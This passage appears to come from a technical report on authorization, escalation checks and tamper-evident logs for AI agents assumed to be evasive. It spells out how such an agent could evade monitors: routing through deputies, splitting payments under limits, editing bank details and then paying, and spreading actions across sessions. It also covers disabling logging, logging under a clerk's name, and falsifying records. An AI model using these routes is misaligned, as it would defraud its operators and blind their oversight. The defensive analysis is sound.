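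But editing account numbers is part of the agent's job, so the company would need an exception. Rajani and colleagues let a designer *endorse* code that is supposed to act on the requester's influence. Even Hardy's compiler needs this exception, because the bill properly depends on the customer's program. Endorsed code falls outside the guarantee, though, so an evasive agent would look there first. A company could reasonably require a phone call to the supplier before endorsing a new account number.

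### Tokens that carry the original requester

In the example, the request to the payroll database identified only the reporting service's account. Dantuluri and Sundi describe a standard called OAuth Token Exchange, in which each step of a delegated task can produce a new token that records the chain of delegation. The database would then receive a token showing that the reporting service is acting for the accounts-payable agent, which is acting for a particular person in finance, and could use that information to refuse the request.

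Whether the deputy refuses depends on which link in the chain it checks. The remedy in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* is for the deputy to act with the permissions of the user who started the task. This works when the user asks for more than they are allowed. But if the finance director started the accounts-payable run, the director may be entitled to read payroll, in which case the agent's payroll request passes. An evasive agent that works for several people therefore has reason to wait for a task from the director before requesting payroll.

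The chain can also break. Suppose the reporting service lets callers save report definitions and runs all saved reports at midnight from its own account. The agent saves the payroll report in the afternoon and collects it the next morning, and the token that reached the database identifies only the service as the requester. Surapani and colleagues describe the general problem, in which systems compress or lose context at each step until an action is properly authenticated but detached from its original authorization.

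### Granting only the overlap

A stricter rule gives each call only the permissions that everyone in the chain has:

$$G_{\text{call}} = G_{\text{director}} \cap G_{\text{agent}} \cap G_{\text{service}}$$

The agent has no payroll permission, so the call has none either, no matter who started the task or how the agent words the request. If the company also applies this rule to saved reports, a requester that deliberately goes through the service gains no authority by doing so. This remedy is the hardest to evade of those discussed so far.

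It is also the one most likely to break the service. Hardy warns anyone trying to solve the problem without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too. Under the overlap rule, the compiler cannot write (SYSX)STAT because customers can't. An administrator could let customers write the file, but then any customer could overwrite it by naming it for debugging output. The alternative is an exemption that lets the compiler use its own authority for statistics, which brings back the original problem of telling its two authorities apart.

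### Credentials that can only narrow

A related approach applies to authority that one agent passes to another. When an agent delegates, the new credential may drop permissions but never add any. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, state the rule for a system they built. Each grant lists a purpose, kinds of data $L$, operations $O$, destinations $S$, and a number $d$ that limits further delegation. A child grant $c$ is valid only if its purpose falls within that of its parent $p$, and

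$$L_c \subseteq L_p, \quad O_c \subseteq O_p, \quad S_c \subseteq S_p, \quad d_c < d_p$$

Revoking a grant also revokes everything derived from it, which matters against an agent that keeps old credentials. In five tests, a worker tried to send data after its task had been cancelled. DelegateGuard stopped all five attempts, while a plain list of allowed tools let them through because the destinations were still on the list.

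Narrowing a grant does not ensure that the original grant was the right size. Zhou and Zhang note that in some designs a language model selects the scope by matching it to the task description, which an evasive agent may have written. Tran-Truong and colleagues found that adding a single external destination "for convenience" to the original grant let 30 of 45 attacks succeed, with no change to the enforcement software.

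### "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi come closest to assuming a deliberately evasive agent. In their threat model, an attacker may control everything any agent's model produces. They have prompt injection in mind, but the assumption covers an evasive model equally well. They require that even such an agent must not exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, must not be able to use a stolen credential from another machine or program, and must leave a record that traces its actions.

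They built a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a cryptographic credential that belongs to the running program and changes automatically.
2. A person's login produces the first token, which states what the task may do.
3. When an agent delegates, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the agent receiving it.
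4. The broker checks every tool call against the token, with no model involved, and adds the delegation chain to a tamper-evident log.
5. If somebody revokes a token, every token derived from it stops working.

These steps are meant to satisfy eight requirements: a traceable chain, narrowing, binding to one holder, short lifetimes, key rotation, revocation, a complete audit record, and decisions made outside the model. In Dantuluri and Sundi's view, making decisions outside the model makes the other seven possible.

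For comparison, they wrote a default system modelled on common practice, in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what it may do. They ran four kinds of attack on both: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain permissions through injected text, and a compromised sub-agent.

| Measure | Default system | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack that succeeded | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
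| Actions within reach of a compromised sub-agent, out of 8,100 | 8,100 | 1.5 on average |
| Direct attacks on the broker's design that succeeded | Not applicable | 0 of 11 |
| Random or altered tokens accepted | Not applicable | 0 of 200,000 |
| Time per decision | Not reported | About 2.6 microseconds |

Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none confines delegated authority by default. MCP's authorization specification confines it only partly.

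The figure of 1.5 is an average over 2,000 random scenarios, and the contrast with 8,100 is partly due to the size chosen for the simulated company. The paper acknowledges this and puts more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach depends on its task, not on the size of the company. So a firm can connect ten thousand more resources without exposing them to every agent.

The evidence is thin. The tests used no live language model, and the broker handled abstract pairs of tools and resources, which somebody would have to map onto real calls. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the code. They also report that the broker fails one test by design, in which an attacker who can present another agent's identity uses that agent's stolen token. An evasive agent that administers the servers that issue identities might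 be able to do this.

The broker can block a confused deputy only if the misuse falls outside the token's limits, because it decides from the token and those limits alone. In the payroll case, the outcome depends on which credential the reporting service uses for its own query. If the service has to present a token derived from the agent's, the broker refuses the query. If the service has a standing credential for payroll, the broker allows both requests, because the agent has permission to request a summary and the service has permission to read payroll.

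### Deputies that need more authority than their callers

Many services exist to do what their callers can't. A manager may need to know a department's total staff costs without seeing anyone's salary, so the reporting service has to read salaries that the manager isn't allowed to see. The overlap rule would forbid every such report.

If the accounts-payable agent may also request totals, it can ask for the total of a department with one employee. The service could block that request by refusing totals that cover fewer than ten people. (The agent might still subtract one permitted total from another, but that problem belongs with chains of permitted calls.) The company now relies on the service's own code to decide what is safe to release, so someone has to anticipate cases like the one-employee department before the agent finds them.

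Destinations raise the same difficulty as the genuine and false maintenance invoices. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a monitor ignores the content and volume of messages and lets an agent write somewhere outsiders can read, it will also let the agent post a secret there. They tested 26 attacks, many of which stayed within the attacker's granted authority. DelegateGuard let three through, all using a code-review comment that was legitimately visible to the public. A monitor that searched outgoing messages for the secret caught every attack, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks. They recommend combining the two kinds of check and inspecting content only where outsiders can see the result. However, their content monitor looked for a known marker, which an evasive agent could avoid by paraphrasing the secret.

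### Deputies that can be persuaded

A requester could give Hardy's compiler a misleading file name but could not persuade it with arguments. If the deputy is a language model, the requester can try both.

In tests by Tran-Truong and colleagues, two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, received malicious instructions through documents, shared memory or messages from another agent. One proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and the other in 44. Both models are far weaker than those a company would now choose for approving payments, so the rates are little evidence of how current products would behave. DelegateGuard blocked all of the proposed actions, but only because each one exceeded the deputy's grant.

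The second agent in the accounts-payable case is a harder problem because it is authorised to approve large payments. The accounts-payable agent can attach a note to a $14,000 invoice saying that the usual purchase order is missing because of an emergency repair. If the second agent believes the note and approves the invoice, no capability, token or overlap rule will block the payment. An approver that knows the note is false and approves anyway is colluding, which calls for different defences. The company can make the second agent harder to persuade by giving it the purchase order and delivery record from their original sources and leaving out the first agent's explanation. That would delay payment in some genuine emergencies.

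A human approver who relies on the agent's description is in much the same position. DelegateGuard requires user confirmation or an organizational rule before data can go to a new external destination, but Tran-Truong and colleagues list a wrongly confirmed destination among the remaining failures.

Software can at least make sure that people get what they approved. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which each approval applies to a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. The agent can't obtain approval for a $3,100 payment to one supplier and then use it to pay another. However, it can still submit an accurate, correctly formatted request for a payment that shouldn't be made, such as $3,100 to the contractor who never turned up.

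## Privilege escalation through chains of permitted tools

*Privilege escalation* means gaining authority beyond what the operator granted. An agent can do this by combining permitted operations, without borrowing another program's permissions or breaking a rule. For example, an accounts-payable agent needs permission to edit suppliers' bank details, because suppliers change banks, and to release payments. If it does both for the same supplier, it can send the company's money to any account it chooses. An approver who checks one operation at a time can approve every step of this theft.

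Reviewing combinations of tools takes far more work than reviewing the tools. An agent with 20 tools has

$$\binom{20}{2} = 190 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{20}{3} = 1140 \text{ triples}$$

and that ignores the order of the steps, which often matters. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each triple would need 95 hours, and one more tool would add another 190 triples. Even then the reviewer would miss chains that use a single tool many times. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, noted that the basic operations of a protection system look simple but can interact in very complicated ways, so informal arguments for security tend to miss what an adversary could use.

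### Two chains in the accounts-payable case

Suppose the company owes a genuine supplier $8,000. The agent takes three steps:

1. It replaces the account number in the supplier's record.
2. It pays the invoice.
3. It restores the old number.

The system permits all three. The supplier is approved, the amount is below $10,000, and a three-way match succeeds because the invoice, purchase order and delivery record are all real. Anyone who later compares the vendor record with the original contract will find the correct account number.

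The attribute rule that blocks payments to a supplier for 30 days after its bank details change would help catch the theft, because it checks for an earlier call as well as the payment itself. The agent could wait out the 30 days, but the company couldn't pay the supplier in the meantime, and most suppliers would ask why.

The agent can also do a lot of damage with one tool. Suppose it releases 40 payments of $9,500:

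$$40 \times \$9{,}500 = \$380{,}000$$

Every payment is under the $10,000 limit, so the second agent never reviews them. At twenty payments a day, the theft takes two days. The $40,000 daily ceiling would allow only four such payments a day and stretch the theft to ten working days, which gives people more time to notice. The company needs both the ceiling and the 30-day rule, because the ceiling wouldn't stop one $8,000 payment to a changed account and the 30-day rule wouldn't stop 40 payments to accounts that never changed.

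### When a right can leak

Companies want to find such problems before an agent does. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied the narrower question of whether a particular principal could ever obtain a particular permission, given the current permissions and the rules for changing them.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, modelled a system as a table with a row for each principal and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that the principal has to the resource. Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of steps, which may add or remove a right, or create or destroy a principal or resource. For example:

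```
SHARE_READ(manager, clerk, report):
    if manager owns report
    then add "read" to cell (clerk, report)
```

A table *leaks* a right if some sequence of commands puts that right in a cell that lacked it. Many leaks, such as sharing a report, are harmless. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting trustworthy principals from the table before checking for leaks. A company would leave out the administrators it trusts and check which rights everyone else, including the agent, could obtain.

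They proved that no general procedure can answer this for every system. Their proof builds a table that behaves like a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

1. Each square of the tape becomes a principal, and each principal owns the next one.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that this principal has to itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, at the square the machine is reading.
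3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that replaces the old symbol and state with new ones. If the machine runs past the last square, the command creates another principal.
4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state.

A procedure that could detect every leak could therefore determine whether any given machine ever reaches its final state. This is a version of the halting problem, which no procedure can solve.

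The proof depends on commands that can keep creating principals. Without them, the table has a finite number of possible states, so a program could in principle check them all, but Harrison and colleagues showed that this may take impractically long. The question is also decidable if each command performs only one step, though few real systems are that simple. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard the one-step case is, but the general result still holds.

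Harrison and colleagues warned that this theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all systems but does not rule out a proof about a particular system.

A company's cloud permissions can come close to the general case, because administrators, and often programs, can create accounts and roles, write new rules, and pass on the right to do so. No product can promise to find every route to a permission in every such system. But the company only needs to analyze its own system, and it can make that easier, for example by barring agents from creating accounts or roles.

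### Searching for escalation paths

The *take-grant* model shows how much it helps to restrict the rules. It represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B carries the rights that A has to B. Only four kinds of change are possible:

- If A has the "take" right to B, A can copy any right that B has.
- If A has the "grant" right to B, A can give B any right that A has.
- A can create something new and receive rights to it.
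- A can give up rights.

Jones and colleagues found an algorithm that needs only time proportional to the size of the graph to decide whether a principal can obtain a right, even though principals can create new principals without limit. Existing rights travel only along "take" and "grant" arrows, so the algorithm can look for a connecting route instead of trying every sequence of commands.

In cloud systems, permission to act under another role roughly corresponds to "take", and permission to attach rules to a role roughly corresponds to "grant". Real cloud rules have conditions and exceptions that the take-grant model omits. A finding that the simplified graph is safe therefore applies to the real system only if the simplification hasn't left out an escalation route.

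A search of a company's permission graph works roughly like this:

1. List the accounts, roles, programs and resources.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever A can obtain B's authority, for example by acting under B's role or by editing a program that runs as B.
3. Start from the agent, follow the arrows and mark everything it can reach.
4. Where a step needs two permissions together, add its arrow once the agent can obtain both. Repeat until nothing new appears.

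Suppose the accounts-payable agent can edit the settings of a nightly export program that runs under a finance role. If those settings determine what the program does, the agent can use that role. If the role can assign other roles, the agent can make itself an administrator. An ordinary review of the agent's account would show only a harmless-looking permission to edit export settings. The search shows the whole path, and the company can break it by removing the finance role's power to assign roles, which an export program doesn't need.

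*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, applied an extended take-grant model to an existing computer system to look for weaknesses and ways to fix them. Similar searches work on networks. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a method for finding chains of connected computers that let data pass improperly, even though inspectors have accredited each computer. If the classes of data form a simple ladder from public to secret, its running time grows with

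$$CD^2 + LD$$

where $C$ is the number of computers, $D$ the number of classes and $L$ the number of links. The previous best method grew with $C^3D$. For 1,000 computers, 5,000 links and four classes, the formulas give 36,000 and 4 billion (ignoring constant factors), so a company could afford to repeat the newer search after every change.

A search finds only the routes that somebody has put in the graph. It wouldn't have shown the stray credentials that agents found during the Hugging Face attack, unless somebody already knew about them. It also can't find either of the accounts-payable thefts, because the agent already has permission to edit bank details and release payments and doesn't need to gain any more.

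### Remembering earlier actions

To catch those thefts, a check has to evaluate each call together with earlier ones. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes the wider class of risk as actions that seem reasonable alone but that a system should not carry out given the session's history. These actions need not involve bad intent. For example, one agent might look up a contact's phone number and another later write it into calendar notes that other people can read.

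Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, groups tools into types of action, such as reading, deleting and sending data outside the company, and lists pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. Let $H$ be the types of action so far, $X$ the list of forbidden pairs, and $\tau(a)$ the type of a new action $a$. A gateway outside the model refuses the action if

$$\{\tau(a), h\} \in X \quad \text{for some } h \in H$$

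It can also refuse longer sequences. Grouping the tools by type keeps the list of prohibited pairs manageable. In one test suite, 32 tools form 496 pairs, but Muruaga sorted them into eight types, which form only 28 pairs, and prohibited seven of these. Each session also has budgets, including one for irreversible effects. The agent can't raise them, and a sub-agent's budgets are reduced by what its parent has already used.

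Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if two conditions hold. Every forbidden outcome must require a pair of action types that is on the gateway's list of blocked pairs, and the gateway must handle requests one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass before it recorded either. On InjecAgent, a set of simulated attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair let 39.9% of them succeed.

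Another of Muruaga's tests inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. This simulates an evasive agent more closely than most tests do, but Muruaga acknowledges that it doesn't represent an adversary who mixes harmful and legitimate calls over many turns or adapts to refusals.

A payment budget would stop the 40 payments if they all happened in one session. The changed bank account is harder to prevent, because the agent's job includes both editing and paying. If the company forbids that pair of actions, the agent can't pay anyone after correcting a supplier's postcode. If the declared task authorises both types of action, Muruaga's system removes the pair from its list of forbidden pairs. The system also relies on other software to check individual values, such as which vendor an action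 concerns.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that records how information moves as well as which actions occur. SEAgent builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, labels them "trusted" or "personal", for example, and looks for forbidden paths. One rule blocks a moderately or highly sensitive action if unfiltered information from outside led to it. In the paper's tests, SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks that used planted instructions to zero.

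That rule would be awkward in accounts payable, where most payments start with an outsider's invoice. The design also assumes that agents exceed their privileges only when an outsider prompts them to, which excludes a deliberately evasive agent. SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, and a user who clicks "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception. A company could add a rule about editing and then paying, but someone would have to anticipate that sequence.

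### Following causes and data

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, check an action against a graph of the messages, tool calls and results that may have influenced it. Their monitor, FORGE, applies rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. A rule for the accounts-payable agent might read:

```
Deny(p) :- Payment(p, vendor),
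           BankChange(e, vendor),
           not Confirmed(e).
```

This rule denies payment `p` if the same vendor's bank details changed in event `e` and nobody has confirmed the change. It still allows payments to other vendors, which forbidding the pair of action types would block. Datalog always reaches a definite answer on a finite set of facts, and in Palumbo and colleagues' customer-service tests the median check took less than a millisecond.

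FORGE also stopped misconduct that no attacker had prompted. In a drug-safety application, agents restrained only by written instructions accessed data from the US Food and Drug Administration without authorisation 40 times in 15 trials, but never did so with FORGE.

The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts it uses describe events correctly. Palumbo and colleagues assume nothing about why an agent acts, so the guarantee covers an evasive agent as well as a hijacked one. But the rule above would be useless if the agent could record its own confirmation. Like Progent, FORGE also explains its refusals to the agent, and an evasive agent could exploit those explanations.

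Some facts are uncertain, such as whether a document is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to basic facts and calculates what they imply about a later action. This would help when labels are uncertain, but somebody must then choose how much risk to accept.

Information-flow labels attach the restriction to the data. If the agent computes a figure from a confidential file, the figure becomes confidential too, and a check can stop it from leaving the company no matter how many steps the agent takes. Zhou and Zhang describe one such system, CaMeL, which separates planning from data processing and uses an interpreter to track which values depend on which. The protection depends on correct original labels and sound rules for removing them.

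Labels spread until almost everything carries a strict one. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so a cautious system treats all of the input as an influence. Labels also don't ensure that a value is correct. Ji and colleagues asked an agent running on CaMeL to give the owner's daughter access to a house, using an ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in that message supplied a different ID, so the agent let in the wrong person even though it followed the correct plan.

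Labels would not help with the 40 payments, since no confidential data goes anywhere it shouldn't. They could help with the changed account if the payment system required a label showing that someone other than the agent had verified the account number.

All four approaches have results on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks in which researchers had also tested Progent:

| Approach | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on legitimate work |
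|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden combinations and budgets | 75–100% (theft of data or money) | 0% | 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks completed, with a simulated human approver |
| Patterns in interaction graphs | 39.1% | 0% | 68.3% correct instead of 73.0%, on a different benchmark |
| Rules over event graphs | 14.1% | 0.9% | 62.5% of tasks completed instead of 83.7% |
| Information-flow labels | 14.1% | About the same as event graphs | 33.2% of tasks completed instead of 83.7% |

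Only the event-graph and label results come from the same experiment, so readers can't use the table to rank all four. In that experiment, the event-graph rules protected about as well as labels and let the agent finish nearly twice as many legitimate tasks. None of the tests involved an agent pursuing an aim of its own.

### Splitting the work across sessions and accounts

An agent that knows how long a check keeps its record of past actions can spread its own actions over a longer period. The system in *Bounded Agents* blocked 23 of the 24 attack variants Muruaga tried. The successful variant read data in one session and sent it in another. The accounts-payable agent could similarly change a supplier's bank details on Monday and pay the supplier in a new session on Tuesday. SEAgent clears its graph after each round of work. A memory component can restore relevant earlier events, but a language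 model selects which ones.

A longer memory causes more false alarms. Ji and colleagues clear the graph because a permanent one could link a web search to an unrelated photo request and trigger a false report of an attack. The accounts-payable agent probably edits one supplier's record and pays a different supplier most days. If the system kept every edit in memory, it would treat these actions as a forbidden pair, and the agent would soon be unable to work.

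*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a design that makes it harder for an agent to escape its access history by starting a new session. A session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Any access to sensitive data stays on the session's record, even after the system withdraws that access. Only an owner can begin a new session, by starting a task, and sub-agents inherit the session's history. But the design can't track data that the agent passes to an unrelated principal, and it would help less if the agent could persuade an owner to start a convenient new task.

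A better remedy for payments is to keep the history with the resource. If the vendor record includes the date of the last bank change and an independent confirmation, the payment system can check both in every session, whichever account makes the request. The 30-day rule works this way. Zhou and Zhang mention a similar system, GAAP, which keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

Payment limits should also cover the company's bank account as a whole. If three agent accounts each have a $40,000 daily limit, together they can pay out $120,000 a day, whether or not the agents coordinate. *Concordat* (2026), a system for managing agents' sessions, avoids a similar problem in delegation by subtracting a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's budget.

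Duplicate checks can also miss an agent's repeated requests. Conventional software repeats a failed request with the same identifier, so a service can recognise it. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead split the request, change its details or use another tool, so the identifiers no longer match.

Knowing the policy is much more useful against some limits than others. An agent that knows a monitor flags payments to new vendors can choose an old vendor and avoid detection completely. An agent that knows about a firm ceiling learns only how much it can take. If the ceiling is $C$ a day and the company takes $T$ working days to notice, the loss is at most

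$$L_{\max} = C \times T$$

At $40,000 a day, the loss over 20 working days is $800,000. That is large, but splitting the payments or spreading them over more sessions won't increase it.

### The enforcing software as a target

All of this depends on the enforcement software working. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a policy to hold. In *Bounded Agents* it includes the service that identifies accounts, the policy engine, the gateway, the policy files, the approval service and the store of records. Muruaga assumes the adversary can't compromise any of these, and Palumbo and colleagues make a similar assumption about FORGE.

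If the trusted computing base includes a model, its security guarantee is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an agent that made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. They note that attackers can also search for inputs that fool a model, which should work better than repeated guessing. They think provable defences may be impossible with a probabilistic trusted computing base.

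Conventional software is more predictable, but it still has flaws. An early version of Concordat accepted negative allowances, so delegating work could increase the parent's budget. It also let agents keep running after they had used up their dollar budget. Both flaws were in simple code, and either could have defeated a spending limit whose design appeared sound. The developers have fixed both.

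More code usually means more flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that software has one serious flaw per 10,000 lines and that an agent finds each flaw independently with probability $q$. With $n$ flaws, the chance that it finds at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

| Size of the trusted computing base | Flaws | $q = 0.1\%$ | $q = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lines | 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 lines | 100 | 9.5% | 99.4% |

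The larger system would probably withstand the weaker agent but almost certainly not the stronger one, which the smaller system would still withstand 95% of the time. The case for a small trusted computing base therefore gets stronger as agents get better at finding flaws. This is already a practical concern, since an agent escaped its restrictions through a previously unknown flaw during the Hugging Face attack. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own code, but they have to fix every serious one because an agent may need only one.

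Checks that look across calls tend to need more code than checks on single calls because they have to store history, track dependencies and keep simultaneous requests in order. Muruaga's test version has about 2,500 lines, while the broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built to check delegated tokens has about 160. Both are small, but these counts exclude the operating system and other underlying software, which are also part of the trusted computing base.

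A company can therefore keep the decision-making component small, run it on a machine the agent can't reach, and have the system refuse requests when that component fails. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee excludes any policy that lets an agent modify the rules or the monitor, so it wouldn't cover an agent that maintains the monitor's server.

Enforcing the most important limits in a separate system also helps. If the company's bank caps outgoing payments at $40,000 a day, an agent that defeats the company's payment system still has to get past the bank's cap.

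## Whether audit logs can be trusted when the agent wants to hide

A spending cap limits what an agent can take in a day, but the total loss also depends on how many days pass before somebody notices. People mostly notice by reading the audit log or by getting an alert from software that reads it. An agent that wants to keep stealing therefore has reason to tamper with the log, or to act so that even an accurate log looks normal.

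A log can fail in four ways, and each requires different access:

| Failure | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters an entry | The agent changes the payee in yesterday's record | Write access to the log or to the server that stores it |
| An event leaves no entry | The agent copies suppliers' bank details and nothing records it | Permission to change logging settings, or a route that nothing logs |
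| An entry names the wrong principal | The record of a payment carries a clerk's name | The clerk's session or password, or a shared account |
| True entries mislead | The log shows $3,100 for maintenance that nobody carried out | Only the permissions its job requires |

The accounts-payable agent has no access to the log, so it can't alter entries or switch logging off. It can still mislead a reviewer with true entries. It can also get the wrong name into the payroll database's log by querying through the reporting service, because those queries are logged under the service's account. An agent that maintains servers may be able to do all four.

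### Making alterations visible

None of the agents in METR's 44 incidents effectively erased its logs, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions. Companies therefore have reason to protect logs before the problem gets worse.

A tamper-evident log lets a checker mathematically detect later changes or deletions. It relies on a one-way hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a hash. Anyone can compute the hash from the data, but recovering the data from the hash, or finding different data with the same hash, is impractical.

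Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine that keeps a log and that an intruder might one day take over. The machine starts by sharing a secret key $A_0$ with a trusted computer elsewhere. It then does the following for each entry $j$:

1. It encrypts the data $D_j$ and computes a hash that also covers the previous hash, so that each entry depends on all earlier ones: $Y_j = H(Y_{j-1}, E(D_j), W_j)$, where $W_j$ is the type of entry.
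2. It computes an authentication code for $Y_j$, which nobody can produce without the current key $A_j$.
3. It replaces the key with its own hash, $A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$, and permanently deletes the old key.

Suppose an agent takes over the machine just after entry 500 and finds the key $A_{501}$. To rewrite entry 320, it would need $A_{320}$, which it can't get because it can't run the hash function backwards. The agent can delete entries but can't forge replacements. The trusted computer still has $A_0$ and can compute every later key from it, so it discovers the damage the next time the two machines communicate.

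The scheme detects deletion but cannot prevent it. Prevention takes hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. The scheme also doesn't protect entries made after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine records. Schneier and Kelsey call this the main limitation, and add that an intruder might even log a fake attack hours after the real one. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey repeats that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

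The scheme assumes that the machine was trustworthy until some moment. If an evasive agent has administered the logging server from the start, there may never have been a trustworthy period to protect. The better remedy is to send each entry to the trusted computer at once, which requires a reliable connection that is always available. Most companies have one. Schneier and Kelsey mention this option but set it aside because they were designing for machines that are often offline, such as electronic wallets.

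But then somebody has to check the computer that stores the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that the log keeper is untrusted and has to prove its good behaviour to auditors. Their *history tree* puts a hash of each entry at the bottom, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains for a similar log, changing any record changes every hash above it. After each new entry, the log keeper signs and publishes the top hash, which commits it to everything in the log so far.

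To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the log keeper supplies the entry and three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor recomputes the top hash and compares it with the published one. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a million entries need about

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$$

hashes, and at most about twice that in Crosby and Wallach's design. In their prototype, a proof for a log of 80 million entries took about 3 kilobytes. A simple chain, in which the auditor has to follow every link, might need 800 megabytes.

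A second kind of proof shows that today's commitment extends last week's without changing anything. Without this proof, the log keeper could keep one history for the accountants and another for everyone else. Auditors also have to exchange the commitments they receive, or they might each verify a different history.

If each branch of the tree also records the largest payment beneath it, an auditor who asks for every payment above $9,000 can verify that the log keeper left none out. This would help catch an agent that makes many payments just below $10,000.

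The history tree's remaining gaps are mostly in how the log is checked and how entries get into it. A log keeper that knows nobody will check a commitment can tamper with whatever that commitment covers, so at least one honest auditor has to keep asking for proofs. Crosby and Wallach also trust whoever submits an entry to submit it correctly. If the accounts-payable agent writes its own log entries, it can submit false ones, and the tree will preserve them unchanged.

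### Who may touch the log

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue whose current revision dates from 2020, deals with the same problem mainly through permissions. It calls for organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to send an alert when they detect any of these. It also lists seven ways to strengthen this protection. Three concern where records are stored: on write-once media, on a physically separate system, or on a different operating system, so that one flaw doesn't expose both the audited machine and its records. A fourth is to protect the records cryptographically. The other three limit what people can do: only some privileged users can manage logging, others get read-only access, and two people must approve a deletion or transfer.

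NIST explains that people with privileged access who are being audited may block logging or change records. For the same reason, security staff who administer access control shouldn't also administer audit functions. Both points apply to agents, so an agent that maintains user accounts should not be able to configure the log that records its work.

A company that follows these rules has largely dealt with altered entries, at modest cost. But write-once storage protects a record only after the record is written to it. Under the catalogue, organisations should also let authorised people change what a system logs, sometimes within minutes, for example to save resources. An agent with that permission can turn off the relevant logging, act, and turn it back on, without having to delete anything. Any change to the logging settings should therefore create its own entry in a log that the agent can't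 configure.

### Events that leave no entry

An agent can sometimes avoid the log without any special permission. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security company, noticed that some audit-log entries were missing when he used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, to generate them for a test. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it on the user's behalf. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the log stayed empty if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file.

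The researcher found the gap by chance, so other users had probably triggered it too. Pistachio also reports that the technology chief of Zenity, another security company, had found and disclosed the problem a year earlier. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025 and notes that Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers. Microsoft's chief executive now asks for tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, but a hash tree built over that log would have passed every check because nobody had altered any entry.

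Companies can find missing log entries by comparing the log with a record someone else keeps. If the bank statement shows 412 transfers and the payment log shows 411, one transfer is missing from the log. This works well for payments because banks keep their own records, but less well for reading files, which usually leaves no second record unless the file store keeps one. An evasive agent would therefore find it easier to hide stealing information than stealing money.

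### Whose name is on the entry

Many companies let an agent log in as the employee it works for. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that every later log then shows the agent's actions as that employee's. An evasive agent that can use both its own account and a clerk's open session can do its normal work under its own name and release a false payment under the clerk's, so the investigation would start with the clerk.

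An agent can end up with other people's credentials without stealing them. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) examines agents with a shared memory that contains the logins of 99 simulated users, left there by earlier tasks. When an agent begins a task for one user, it may see another user's login from that memory. The study measures how often the agent sees such a login, how often it then uses it, and how often that use changes something in the wrong account. Multiplying the three rates gives the rate of harm. Any call the agent makes with another user's login carries that user's session token, so a service that logs only the token's owner would record the wrong person.

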